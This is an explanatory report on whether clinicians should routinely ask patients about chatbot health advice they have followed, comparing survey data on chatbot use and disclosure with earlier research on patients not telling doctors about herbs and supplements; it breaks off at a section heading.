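# Should clinicians routinely ask patients about chatbot health advice they have followed?

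## What would clinicians be asking about, and how many patients does it concern?

An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers typed or spoken questions in conversation. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on a vast body of text to produce new text in reply. About a third of adults in the United States now ask chatbots health questions. They ask what is causing a symptom, what a blood test means, which treatments exist, or whether they need to see a doctor, and some act on the answers. The doctor, nurse or pharmacist who treats them may not know they did so.

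For decades, many patients have taken herbs and dietary supplements without telling their clinicians, and researchers have tested ways of asking that prompt patients to disclose this. Whether clinicians should routinely ask about chatbot advice depends partly on how far that research applies to it, and partly on what patients do with chatbot answers.

### What a chatbot does with a health question

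A search engine returns a list of web pages already written for anyone to read, whereas a chatbot generates a reply to one person from their prompt (whatever they typed, said or uploaded) and the conversation so far. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, count this directness among the chatbot's advantages over a page of links.

Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections, told the Associated Press that when a symptom bothers her, she describes it to ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor (PBS, 2026). The answer depends on what she includes. If she left out the injections, she might get quite different advice, and the reply might not warn her that a fact was missing. Margot Burnell, president of the Canadian Medical Association, complained to CP24 that chatbot advice looks definitive even though the chatbot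 lacks a clear picture of the person's medical history (*Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources*, 2026).

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 41% of people who had used AI for health in the past year had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. They make up 13% of all adults. The advice a patient reports may therefore include a chatbot's interpretation of the clinician's own notes.

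The third peculiarity is that a chatbot's answer has no public copy, which is awkward for anybody taking a history. A clinician can open a hospital web page that a patient mentions, but a chatbot's reply survives, if at all, as a transcript in the patient's account. Asking the same question a week later may produce a different reply.

### Use, influence and followed advice

Surveys often group together three things that a clinician would want to distinguish. A man who asks a chatbot about his blood pressure tablets, reads the answer and thinks no more of it has used a chatbot for health. If he instead arrives at his next appointment with a new worry about side effects, the answer has influenced him. If he stops the tablets, he has followed advice. Followed advice here means advice that led the patient to do something, such as starting, stopping or changing a treatment, or skipping or seeking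 care.

The line between being influenced by advice and following it is not always sharp. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofit organisations concerned with the cost of care. Among people who had used AI for health information, 46% said it had made them more confident when talking with a clinician, which is a mostly welcome influence. But 19% said AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure, and they probably acted on what they read, if only by refusing the test. AI can also influence people who don't much trust it. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of what they read, and a third distrusted it.

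### How many people use chatbots for health

Most of the published figures concern use, the least consequential of the three. KFF polled American adults twice in 2026, and the second poll asked about frequency of use (KFF, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the most recent large survey, which the Pew Research Center ran in June. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports an older and smaller poll by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago.

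| Survey | Fieldwork | Adults in sample | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke-Garcia (NORC) | 9–13 October 2025 | 1,096 | Had used AI for health information at least once | 27% |
| Raynes and Maese (West Health-Gallup) | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Had sought physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
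| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The estimates differ partly because use has grown. KFF's monthly figure rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% two years later. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest increases came among people aged 45 and older and among first-time users.

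Most of the remaining difference between estimates comes from wording. Pew first asked who uses chatbots at all (51% of adults) and put the health questions only to them (Pew Research Center, 2026). It then read out eight reasons, including working out the cause of a symptom, understanding lab results and getting information one is uncomfortable talking about, and counted anyone who agreed to at least one. Such a list jogs the memory, so it tends to catch people who would answer no to a single general question. Counting only frequent users has the opposite effect. In October 2025 Pew had asked how often people use chatbots for health information, and EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* led with the finding that just 7% do so often or extremely often. In the same survey 59% never did, so roughly four in ten did so at least now and then. YouGov used a still narrower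 measure and found that 8% of Americans turn to AI first.

Survey figures also depend on what counts as AI. About half the respondents to the Canadian survey that CP24 reported turn to AI for health information, but that figure includes the AI summaries above Google's search results. The answer options in West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* are broader still and include smartwatches and fitness apps. Someone who glanced at a search summary has hardly consulted a chatbot, though the summary may still have influenced them.

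This breadth probably explains an oddity in the Gallup figures, which seem to show that more people had used AI for health in the past 30 days than had ever used it. Gallup reports that 25% of adults have used AI for health. Yet 58% of those who had done so in the past 30 days had asked about physical symptoms, and West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* gives the share of all adults who had asked about symptoms in that period as 23%. Dividing 23% by 58% makes recent users about 40% of adults, and the same calculation for nutrition or medication side effects comes within a point or so of that. Respondents most likely recognised their own behaviour once the questions became specific. The discrepancy matters because one of the most quoted numbers in the field, the 14 million Americans who skipped a visit, is based on the larger share.

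The surveys agree on one narrow point, the share of adults who use AI to help decide whether to seek care. KFF found that 16% had done so for a physical problem in the past year, and Pew found that 15% ever use a chatbot for that purpose. Neither figure shows what these people decided.

These percentages all describe adults in general, not patients. Pew found chatbot health use among 44% of people under 30 but only 17% of those aged 65 and over, who make up a large share of patients in many clinics. The figure is therefore likely to be well below a third for a family doctor with mostly elderly patients and well above a third for a student health service.

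### How many follow the advice

Evidence on this is limited, and the best national figure covers only one action, skipping a visit. For *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked 2,407 people whether in the past 30 days they had not seen a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. Fourteen percent said yes. The national projection is about 14 million adults, or one in twenty, in a single month.

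A person may skip a visit after reading something reassuring that never amounted to advice to stay at home, so the survey question about skipped visits also counts some people who were influenced by AI without following its advice. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) adds that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider", but this looks very much like the share who answered no to that yes-or-no question. Many of them may have had no visit to skip, so the figure may overstate how many users clinicians could ask.

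KFF's figures are a better guide to which patients clinicians could ask. Of adults who had used AI for physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider; for mental health, the figure was 42%. These patients had not necessarily followed the AI's advice or mentioned the chatbot to the provider. The rest had no such contact, so clinicians could not have asked them at the time.

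The closest figure for followed advice in general comes from Yun and Bickmore, who surveyed 297 people in May 2024. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants lived in several countries, about a quarter of them in the United States, and their average age was 36. Yun and Bickmore asked which online sources people had used for health in the past year and whether they had followed the advice from each. Only 63 had used a chatbot, and 30 of them had followed its advice. The paper reports this as 48.4% rather than 47.6%, presumably because one person skipped the question. The comparable figures were 63.2% for search engines and 65% for health websites, so in 2024 people were, if anything, more cautious with chatbots.

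With 63 users, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, even before allowing for the fact that people who do online tasks for money are not typical patients. The actions also varied widely. A third of the chatbot users had asked about diet and a third about fitness, while 17 people had asked about medication, and the figure would count someone who took up walking the same as someone who halved a dose. The share of users who act on the advice may have risen since. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*, which covers a survey by Rock Health, a firm that follows the digital health business, reports in its headline that most users act on the responses, though that might include booking an appointment.

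As a rough estimate, if 32% of adults use AI for health in a year and about half of those follow something it suggests, then around 150 in every 1,000 adults have followed chatbot advice in the past year. The two fractions come from different people at different dates, and nobody has measured the combined figure directly. The true share is probably somewhere between one in ten and one in five adults, and much of the advice they followed was harmless.

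### What asking would add to the history

When taking a history, clinicians normally ask about the reason for the visit and how the problem developed, past illnesses and operations, current medicines, allergies, illnesses in the family, and habits and circumstances such as smoking, alcohol and work. Many also ask about non-prescription products. Asking where the patient got the idea to start or stop something is not a standard part of the history. A tablet that the patient stopped taking last month on a chatbot's suggestion may still be on the medication list.

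Routine inquiry means asking every patient, as a standard part of the history or on the intake form. Targeted inquiry means asking only when something about the patient, complaint or setting gives a reason to, such as when a patient has stopped a medicine without explanation or waited unusually long to come in. Routine inquiry adds a little time to every visit, but it doesn't rely on the clinician noticing anything, so it includes patients who give no sign and whom targeted inquiry would miss.

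Either is worth the trouble only if three things hold. The first is that patients do not volunteer the information. If most already did, asking would be redundant. Disclosure means that a patient tells a treating clinician about a treatment used or advice consulted, whether or not the clinician asked. Non-disclosure means that the patient had contact with a clinician and did not tell them. It need not be deliberate, since a patient may not think that a chat on a phone belongs in a medical history.

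The second condition is that patients answer truthfully when asked. If embarrassed patients say "no", asking is worse than useless, because the clinician then records a false reassurance. The third is that knowing changes care. Learning that a patient has stopped taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, should change her care immediately, whereas learning that she has only read about magnesium would change nothing.

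The yield of asking is the number of disclosures that change care for every 1,000 patients asked. Because the shares of patients meeting each condition multiply, a low share for any one condition limits the yield, however high the others are. The rough figure used here is that 150 patients in 1,000 have followed chatbot advice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of them would not have mentioned it unasked, that half of those disclose it when asked, and that the clinician changes care as a result in half of those cases. The yield is then about 19.

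## What did research on herbs and supplements find about what patients tell their doctors?

Researchers began studying patients' silence about herbs in the 1990s, when the products became popular in the United States. *Trend and Pattern of Herb and Supplement Use in the United States* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) cites surveys by Eisenberg and colleagues in which the share of adults using herbs rose from 2.5% in 1990 to 12.1% in 1997. Some herbs interfere with prescription drugs, so researchers also wanted to know whether the doctors prescribing those drugs knew what else their patients were taking.

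In 2004, Robinson and McGrail published a first review of research on whether patients tell their medical providers that they use complementary medicine. It covered twelve papers from 1997 to 2002, with disclosure rates between 23% and 90%, according to *Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers* (Foley, Steel and colleagues, 2019), which updated the review. The update covered 86 papers from 2003 to 2016 and twenty countries, and nearly all the papers were surveys that asked people once about their past behavior. The rates still ranged from 7% to 80%.

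Foley and colleagues pooled fourteen studies of adults that had measured disclosure over the previous twelve months and had no high risk of bias. The pool was meant to cover herbs, vitamins, minerals and other products that people swallow. On average, 33% of users had told a medical provider (95% confidence interval 24% to 43%). The common statement that only one patient in three tells the doctor comes from this figure.

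### How firm is "one third"?

Foley and colleagues also report an I² of 98.6%. I² estimates how much of the variation between studies comes from real differences between them rather than from chance in who took part. It is calculated from Q, a measure of the total variation. If all fourteen studies had measured the same underlying rate, Q would have been about 13, one less than the number of studies, but it was 905. I² is the excess as a share of the total, (905 − 13) / 905, or 98.6%. The review follows a convention that treats anything above 75% as considerable variation between studies.

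The 33% is an average of very different rates from fourteen studies, ranging from 12% among users of traditional medicine in Ghana to 59% in an American national survey. The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in that average, so it can't be used to predict the rate in a particular clinic. A rough calculation from the fourteen rates suggests that a new study of the same kind could find anything from about 10% to 70%.

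The average also depends on how it is calculated. Foley and colleagues used a random-effects model, which gives small studies almost as much weight as large ones when results disagree this much. A clinic survey with 35 users of Chinese herbs therefore gets substantial weight alongside a national survey with 7,493 users of complementary medicine. Counting every person equally gives a rate of just under half, because that national survey supplies almost two thirds of the people.

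That survey also makes it less clear what the 33% refers to. It is the 2012 analysis by Jou and Johnson (2016), *Nondisclosure of complementary and alternative medicine use to primary care physicians*. *Leading Causes of CAM Nondisclosure* (Merry, 2016) reports that 4,399 of the 7,493 respondents had told their physician. This is the same 59%, and it covers every kind of complementary medicine, including yoga and meditation. Foley and colleagues' own table lists only five of the fourteen samples as users of herbs or supplements alone.

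AusDoc's *2 in 3 patients don't tell their doctor about complementary meds* misstated the time span when it reported that just 33% of patients raise the subject "during a consultation". The pooled studies measured disclosure over a whole year, in which a patient may have seen several doctors several times. The rate at a single visit must be lower, and measuring it takes a different method.

### What happened in recorded visits

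The best measurement of single visits comes from a study in the Los Angeles area that audio-recorded 603 patients' visits to 61 providers between November 2011 and May 2013. The providers were 32 primary care physicians, 14 integrative medicine physicians (who combine conventional and complementary treatment), and 15 naturopaths, acupuncturists and chiropractors. *Factors Related to Disclosure and Nondisclosure of Dietary Supplements in Primary Care* (Guzman, Paterniti and colleagues, 2019) drew its interviewees from the same study.

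The researchers told patients that the study was about communication, to avoid making them think about supplements. After the visit, patients listed every supplement they had taken in the past 30 days. The researchers compared the list with the recording and that day's medical record. A product counted as disclosed if the recording contained a discussion of it, or if the patient reported mentioning it and the medical record confirmed this.

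Of the 603 patients, 477 took supplements, for a total of 2,107 products. Among these users, 232 (48.6%) mentioned at least one product to the provider, but only 714 of the products (33.9%) came up. A patient who takes six products and mentions one counts toward the 48.6%, though the product that matters may be among the other five. The similarity between 33.9% and Foley and colleagues' 33% is a coincidence, since the first is a share of products at one visit and the second is a share of people over a year.

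The overall figure also owes a lot to whom the researchers recruited, since nearly half the providers worked outside ordinary primary care.

| Type of provider | Supplement users seen | Mentioned at least one product |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 216 | 57 (26.4%) |
| Integrative medicine | 128 | 92 (71.9%) |
| Complementary medicine | 133 | 83 (62.4%) |

Roughly a quarter of supplement users in primary care mentioned any product at the visit, which is the relevant figure for most patients.

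Recordings are better evidence than recall. A national survey asks people whether they told a doctor about their ginkgo in the past year, but people remember such passing remarks poorly and may be reluctant to admit that they withheld something. A recording avoids both problems and also shows which products came up. The lowest rate in Foley and colleagues' review, 7%, comes from the only other study there that analysed audio, in patients over 50 with a new or worsening problem.

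The Los Angeles study also has weaknesses. It captured one visit per patient, so someone whose doctor had known about their fish oil for years would count as not disclosing it. Patients still listed their products from memory, and any they forgot would make disclosure look more complete than it was. Only about 40% of the people approached were included. Foley and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias and left it out of their pooled estimate. Excluding it was reasonable for an estimate of disclosure over twelve months, but it means that the often-quoted 33% includes no recorded visits.

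### Who was told, and by whom

Providers' views on asking about supplements predicted disclosure better than almost any patient characteristic. After adjustment for other differences, patients whose providers rated asking "very important" were 1.8 times as likely to mention a product as patients whose providers rated it moderately important or lower (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.8). Among primary care physicians alone, the ratio was 2.1 (1.1 to 4.1).

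The result is suggestive but has three weaknesses. Only 5 of the 32 primary care physicians chose "very important", so at ten patients per provider, the primary care ratio depends on at most fifty patients. Providers gave their ratings after the recorded visits, so a doctor who had just had several conversations about supplements may have rated the subject higher. The analysis also relates disclosure to providers' opinions about asking, without directly testing whether they asked.

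Patients' own circumstances mattered little to whether they disclosed their use of herbs and supplements. Patients with more illnesses were no more likely to disclose it, and neither were those who took medicines or scored high on a measure of confidence in managing their own health. Women, white patients and people with more education disclosed more often, but those differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for the type of provider and the other characteristics. Patients were also about as likely to mention a multivitamin as a herb that might interact with a drug.

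Multivitamins made up about a tenth of all the products, and a doctor who never hears about them misses very little. But if patients do not distinguish harmless products from risky ones when deciding what to mention, a doctor cannot assume that what they leave out is unimportant.

### Fear of disapproval, or nobody asked

Of the papers Foley and colleagues reviewed, 25 reported why patients had said nothing. For each reason, the review counts the studies that reported it and the studies in which patients gave it most often.

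| Reason for not telling | Studies reporting it | Studies where it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feared the physician's response or disapproval | 20 | 0 |
| Physician did not ask or was not interested | 19 | 6 |
| Did not think it important or necessary | 18 | 5 |
| Physician lacked relevant knowledge, or it was not their business | 10 | 1 |
| No time, did not think of it, or forgot | 9 | 1 |
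| Thought the treatment was safe | 4 | 1 |
| Not using it at the time, or not regularly | 4 | 1 |
| Earlier bad experience of telling | 4 | 0 |

The first column, which counts the studies where each reason appeared, has shaped how people describe the problem. Foley and colleagues name fear of disapproval as the most commonly cited reason, and AusDoc repeated this under its headline. But the count doesn't show how many patients chose a reason, and a reason sometimes appeared because researchers had listed it as an option. Fear appeared in twenty studies and came first in none of them, whereas not being asked came first in six.

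Jou and Johnson's 2012 data also show that patients more often kept quiet because their physician hadn't asked than because they had met or expected discouragement. The survey gave the 3,094 people who had not told their physician eight possible reasons, three of them about discouragement or a bad reaction, and they could choose more than one. Merry reports that 57% said the physician had not asked, 46% thought the physician did not need to know, and 26% were not using the treatment at the time of the visit. About 2% had been discouraged in the past and about 3% expected to be, according to *Clinical Implications of Herbal Supplements in Conventional Medical Practice*. In an interview, *Many Patients Do Not Tell Their Primary Care Physician About Alternative Medicine* (2016), Jou said that earlier studies had instead stressed patients' worries about a negative reaction.

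Patients may find it easier to blame the doctor for not asking than to admit they were afraid, so the reasons they give may understate fear. In some places, fear does rank higher than not being asked. In Japan, *Inappropriate Usage of Dietary Supplements in Patients by Miscommunication with Physicians* reports reasons from 112 outpatients who had not told their doctors about their supplements. Nineteen expected the doctor to object, and 14 said the doctor never asked. The most common reason, from 25 patients, was that the supplement had nothing to do with their treatment.

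Patients who fear a bad reaction mostly seem to overestimate the risk. In the studies Foley and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 20% of patients who had disclosed their use reported a negative response, and in several studies many more reported an encouraging one. But these patients had chosen to speak, perhaps to doctors they expected to be sympathetic.

A later survey, *Disclosure of conventional and complementary medicine use to medical doctors* (Foley, Steel and colleagues, 2021), covered 302 Australians with chronic conditions who had also seen a complementary practitioner such as a naturopath or massage therapist. Between 63% and 80% of them, depending on the type of practitioner and doctor, said they had told their doctors about all their complementary medicine use. Those who had held something back agreed most strongly that the doctor "did not ask me", at 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 5,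 compared with 3.15 for worry about being judged. But among those who had told their doctors, being asked drew the least agreement of sixteen reasons, and wanting the doctor to understand their health fully drew the most. People with chronic conditions who already see several practitioners will often tell their doctors without being asked, so asking is mainly useful with everyone else.

### What patients said in interviews

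Guzman and colleagues interviewed 78 of the Los Angeles patients by telephone for about half an hour each. They asked why each of 466 supplements had or had not come up at the patient's recent visit. Patients reported disclosing 13% of supplements at primary care visits and 45% at visits to integrative and naturopathic practitioners.

Most patients who didn't tell their doctors about herbs or supplements hadn't decided to withhold the information. "It just didn't occur to me," one said. Others had come about something else, or thought a follow-up visit was the wrong time to bring it up. Several regarded vitamins as a kind of food, and some assumed the doctor already knew. A few described prejudice or lack of interest from doctors. One would not mention having tried D-mannose or probiotics because she felt there was a bias against them. Primary care patients were more likely than the others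 to say they didn't mention supplements because they were beneficial, ordinary or not worth mentioning.

Disclosure was often just as unplanned. Patients mentioned a supplement when the provider asked, or when the conversation turned to something the supplement was for. One patient brought up melatonin because the doctor had asked about sleep. Guzman and colleagues conclude that patients usually decide on the spot to tell a provider, and that most may not disclose by default.

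Patients did not always follow their own rules about when to tell their doctors. Many interviewees said a doctor should know about supplements when prescribing a new drug, but in the recorded visits, only 23 of the 66 supplement users who received a new prescription (35%) mentioned a supplement. The interviews are limited evidence about patients in general because the group was small, urban and highly educated, and the researchers chose people to represent different practices and both kinds of behaviour. But they fit the recordings well, and they explain why so few studies found fear to be the main reason for not telling, since patients who never think of the subject have no reason to fear raising it.

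### Did years of urging raise the rates?

For more than two decades, researchers have told clinicians to ask patients about supplements. The best evidence on whether anything changed comes from the US National Health Interview Survey, a large government survey that included questions on complementary medicine in 2002, 2007 and 2012. The results look encouraging at first.

| Round | How the survey asked about herbs | Share who told | Share of whom |
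|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | General question about "natural herbs" | About 33% | Herb and supplement users |
| 2007 | Card listing 45 products | 45% | Herb and supplement users |
| 2012 | Card listing 22 products | 58% | Users of any complementary medicine who had a primary care physician |

The 2002 rate is from *Patient Disclosure about Herb and Supplement Use among Adults in the US* (2007), which found that men, younger adults, members of ethnic minorities and people who saw doctors less often were less likely to tell. *Translational toxicology* gives the 2007 rate, and adds that under 1% of recent users had told a pharmacist. The 2012 figure is Jou and Johnson's, as Merry reports it. (Their 59% is a plain head count, and the 57.7% behind the table's 58% is presumably adjusted to represent the population.)

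The last increase, between 2007 and 2012, is the most doubtful. Merry notes that 10,158 people in the 2012 survey had used complementary medicine, but only the 7,493 with a primary care physician were counted. If the others are included and none of them told anyone, the disclosure rate falls to 43%. That is the lowest possible rate, but the nearest equivalent from 2002 in Foley and colleagues' table, for complementary medicine of all kinds, is 39%. Much of the apparent rise between 2007 and 2012 could come from leaving out people with no regular doctor.

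The products had changed too. Wu and colleagues describe how the survey replaced an open question with lists that dropped St John's wort, among others. Among people who had taken a supplement in the past 30 days, the share taking fish oil rose from 39% in 2007 to 63% in 2012, while the share taking echinacea fell from 17% to 7.5%. Guzman and colleagues class fish oil among the supplements that primary care providers commonly recommend, and patients can easily tell a doctor about something the doctor suggested. Older patients also disclose more, and people aged 65 and over rose from 11% of herb and supplement users in 2002 to 18% in 2012.

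Some of the increase may still be real. Yoga and t'ai chi involve no product list, and in Foley and colleagues' table the share of yoga users who disclosed their use rose from 25% in the 2002 round to 34% in 2012. For t'ai chi and qigong it rose from 25% to 42%. However, the papers on the 2012 round do not explicitly define disclosure, so even this comparison is rough. Foley and colleagues saw little improvement over the thirteen years since the earlier review, but they were comparing two sets of widely varying studies, so a modest rise would be easy to miss. No one measured whether clinicians had started asking more often, and in 2012 more than half of the people who had not disclosed their use still said that nobody had asked.

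Hospitals offer a stricter test because their staff were already formally required to ask. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, expects staff to document supplements like any other medicine. Gardiner, Sadikova and colleagues (2015), in *Medical Reconciliation of Dietary Supplements; Don't Ask, Don't Tell*, examined how staff at Boston Medical Center did this for 558 inpatients on prescription drugs, drawn from a trial that ran in 2009 and 2010. Of these patients, 333 used supplements (HealthDay, 2015). Among the supplement users, 20% said a provider had asked about supplements, 18% said they had told one, and staff had recorded supplement use for 36%. All three happened for 6% (Medical Xpress, *BMC finds adults do not report dietary supplement use to physicians*, 2015).

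Staff had recorded supplements for twice as many patients as remembered telling anyone about them. Staff may have copied the information from an earlier record or heard it from a relative, or patients who were ill on admission may have forgotten the conversation. If forgetting explains much of the gap, staff asked more often than patients reported, and the 20% is too low. Even in the charts, which don't depend on patients' memory of the conversation, nearly two thirds of users had no supplement on record. Staff recorded supplements less often for older patients, who tend to take more medicines that could interact with supplements, and for patients who identified as Hispanic or as a race other than white.

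## Do patients keep chatbot advice from their doctors in the same way?

Nobody appears to have recorded medical visits to count how often chatbot advice comes up, as the Los Angeles researchers did with supplements. The evidence comes from some interviews and a handful of surveys that ask people to recall whether they told a doctor. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that researchers know "next to nothing" about patients who turn to these tools on their own, which is a little harsh on the subject of disclosure, since at least seven surveys have asked about it. But those surveys asked very different people different questions, and the share who did not tell a doctor ranges from about a fifth to more than four fifths.

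### Four in five Polish users said "no"

The most detailed survey comes from Poland. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) reports the answers of 1,044 adults who filled in an online form in March and April 2026. Of these, 880 had used a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini for health, and 519 had done so "before a medical visit". When asked "Did you tell your physician that you had used AI in this matter?", 428 of those 519 (82.5%) said no and 62 (11.9%) said yes. Another 21 could not remember, and 8 chose "not applicable".

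The result does not show that four in five patients hide their chatbot use from their doctors, and the paper does not report it as a non-disclosure rate. Non-disclosure requires that the patient saw a clinician, which the form did not establish. Someone who consulted ChatGPT before an appointment, felt reassured and cancelled it could truthfully answer "no". The form also did not tie the questions to one illness or period, so a respondent might have had a headache in mind for one answer and a blood test for the next.

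The published counts allow a rough check on how much this matters. Of the 519 people, 74 said the AI's information had led them to decide against attending, but only 8 chose "not applicable", so some people with no visit to report on probably ticked "no". Even if all 74 did, removing them leaves 354 of 445 (80%) who answered "no". Similarly, 82.7% of the 284 people who said they had never given up a visit because of an AI's information answered "no". Cancelled visits can therefore explain only a small part of the result.

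The sample is a bigger problem. The first author posted the invitation on her Instagram account, which is mainly about AI and its use at work, and asked the owners of 15 other accounts to share it. Those accounts had between 8,000 and 73,000 followers and covered topics such as fashion, travel, cooking and parenting. In total, 101 accounts shared the invitation. Two thirds of the respondents were under 45, compared with 42.5% of Polish adults, and under 5% were 65 or older, compared with a quarter of Polish adults. The title they saw began "The patient after a chatbot consultation", which will have appealed most to people with something to say on the subject. The 82.5% figure describes mostly young, digitally active Poles, and there is no good way to use it to estimate the share among patients in an ordinary waiting room.

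### What they did without a doctor

Wójcik and colleagues also asked all 880 people who had used AI for health whether they had changed anything about their health because of AI without first consulting a physician, and 377 (42.8%) had. Among them, the most common changes were to diet or supplements (57.6%) and to the use of over-the-counter medicines (48.0%). Fifty-six people had stopped taking a medicine, which is 14.9% of those who changed something and about 6% of all 880. The survey did not record which medicine, so the 56 may include people who stopped taking a hay fever tablet and people who stopped taking an anticoagulant.

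Men were more likely than women to have changed something (60% against 39%). Among people who used AI before a visit, men were also more likely to have given up a visit because of it (49% against 23%). Women more often took the matter to a doctor, with 79% having requested further tests or a second opinion, compared with 50% of men. However, just over half of all those who used AI before a visit said they had booked one sooner as a result.

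Half of the 880 also said that after using AI they had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendation, yet only 62 people had told a doctor about the AI. The two figures don't strictly conflict, since "questioned" may include private doubts and the answers may concern different visits. But they would be easy to reconcile if patients often raise what a chatbot told them without saying where it came from.

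Some patients say they do. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewed 20 people at an oncology clinic in Türkiye who had been diagnosed in the past six months. Some had told their doctors about the chatbot. Others brought the information along without naming its source because they feared rejection or seeming to disrespect the doctor's expertise. One man of 55 who told his doctor said that the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and said ChatGPT should examine him. Another, aged 62, said his doctor took it well and mentioned using such tools himself. The interviewer was an oncologist who treated some of the participants, which if anything would discourage them from admitting concealment, so these admissions are fairly credible. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common concealment is.

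### Other surveys, other answers

Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used social media to recruit people in Saudi Arabia who had used AI for health in the past year. They asked how respondents' physicians or other health professionals viewed this use, and 66.3% of the 383 respondents chose the answer that they had not told them. This is an awkward way to measure disclosure, though people may feel less accused when asked about their doctor's opinion than if asked directly. The sample was again unusual, since 18% worked in healthcare and 16% held a doctorate.

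Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* that 78.3% of 115 respondents, who were patients with rare diseases or parents of children with them, had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician. This is close to the Polish figure, but 52 of the 115 had never used AI for the disease and so had nothing to discuss. If all 52 are among the 90 who had not discussed it, then 38 of the 63 users (60%) had not discussed it with a clinician.

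The main contrary result comes from an older survey, reported in *Characterizing the Adoption and Experiences of Users of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Health Information* (Ayo-Ajibola, Davis and colleagues, 2024). It surveyed American volunteers in the summer of 2023, and 67.5% of the 517 who had used ChatGPT for health said they had taken the results to a physician. The volunteers came from a registry of people willing to join medical studies, and only 11% of those invited took part. In addition, 43% of the ChatGPT users said that a health professional's recommendation had prompted them to try it, and patients whose doctor suggested the chatbot have little reason to hide their use of it. Around four in ten users also credited an advertisement, a surprisingly high share for a product less than a year old, which raises doubts about how carefully people answered.

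Phreesia, which sells software for checking patients in, reports that 48% of people who use AI for health do not tell their doctor what the chatbot said. Its summary gives neither the sample nor the question wording, and a firm that sells intake forms gains if clinics think they should ask more questions. Zocdoc, which runs a service for booking medical appointments, commissioned a survey of 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthcare providers. *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports that more than a fifth of patients have hidden AI use from their doctor and almost another quarter would.

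It is unclear whether that fifth is a share of all patients or only of those who had asked AI a health question, who made up a little over one in four. In the first case, roughly four in five users have hidden it, much as in Poland, while in the second, one in five has. Hiding is also a stronger word than not telling, so the figure should leave out patients who never thought to bring it up.

| Survey | Who answered | Users who answered | Had not told a clinician |
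|---|---|---|---|
| Wójcik and colleagues | Polish adults, mainly via Instagram, 2026 | 519 | 82.5% |
| Alateeq and colleagues | Saudi adults, via social media, 2026 | 383 | 66.3% |
| Blease and colleagues | Rare-disease patients and parents, mostly American, 2025–26 | 63 | About 60% |
| Phreesia | Patients; method not given | Not given | 48% |
| Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues | American research volunteers, 2023 | 517 | About 33% |
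| Zocdoc | 1,000 American patients | Unclear | More than 20% had "hidden" it |

A representative survey of adults who used a chatbot and then saw a clinician could answer this question, but none seems to exist. KFF came closest, since its poll identified the AI users who later saw a doctor or other provider, but it did not ask whether they had mentioned the AI. Raynes and Maese report that 59% of recent users research with AI before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards, but not whether they discussed the AI with the doctor. Most of the surveys with a usable figure suggest that between half and four fifths of users have not told a clinician. That range includes the two thirds who do not disclose their supplement use over a year, but the comparison is loose because the chatbot surveys mostly set no time limit and some may count people who had no visit.

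### Young people and mental health

The survey with the best sample covers only young Americans and a narrower topic, mental health. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel in November 2025. Of the respondents, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Among those who had, 63.3% had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult.

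That last category combines physicians with parents and teachers, so the researchers did not measure disclosure to clinicians separately. At most 16.4% had told a physician, and the true share is probably far lower, since parents presumably account for much of the category. But most of these young people had no recent occasion to tell a physician. Only 21.1% of all respondents had discussed their mental health with one in the past six months, and 27.7% of that group had used a chatbot for it. Together, these percentages imply that around three in ten chatbot users had discussed their mental health with a physician in that period.

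Those conversations seem to have made little difference to whether users told anyone about their chatbot use. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of having told someone were practically identical for users who had spoken to a physician about their mental health and users who had not (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no difference). If chatbots regularly came up in such talks, the users who had them should have been more likely to have told somebody. But the analysis included only 184 users, 54 of whom had spoken to a physician, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 2.35, so there could be a sizeable effect in either direction. Whether teenagers tell anyone that they asked a chatbot about sadness is also a poor guide to whether a man of 60 will mention that a chatbot explained his cholesterol results.

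### Afraid, or not asked?

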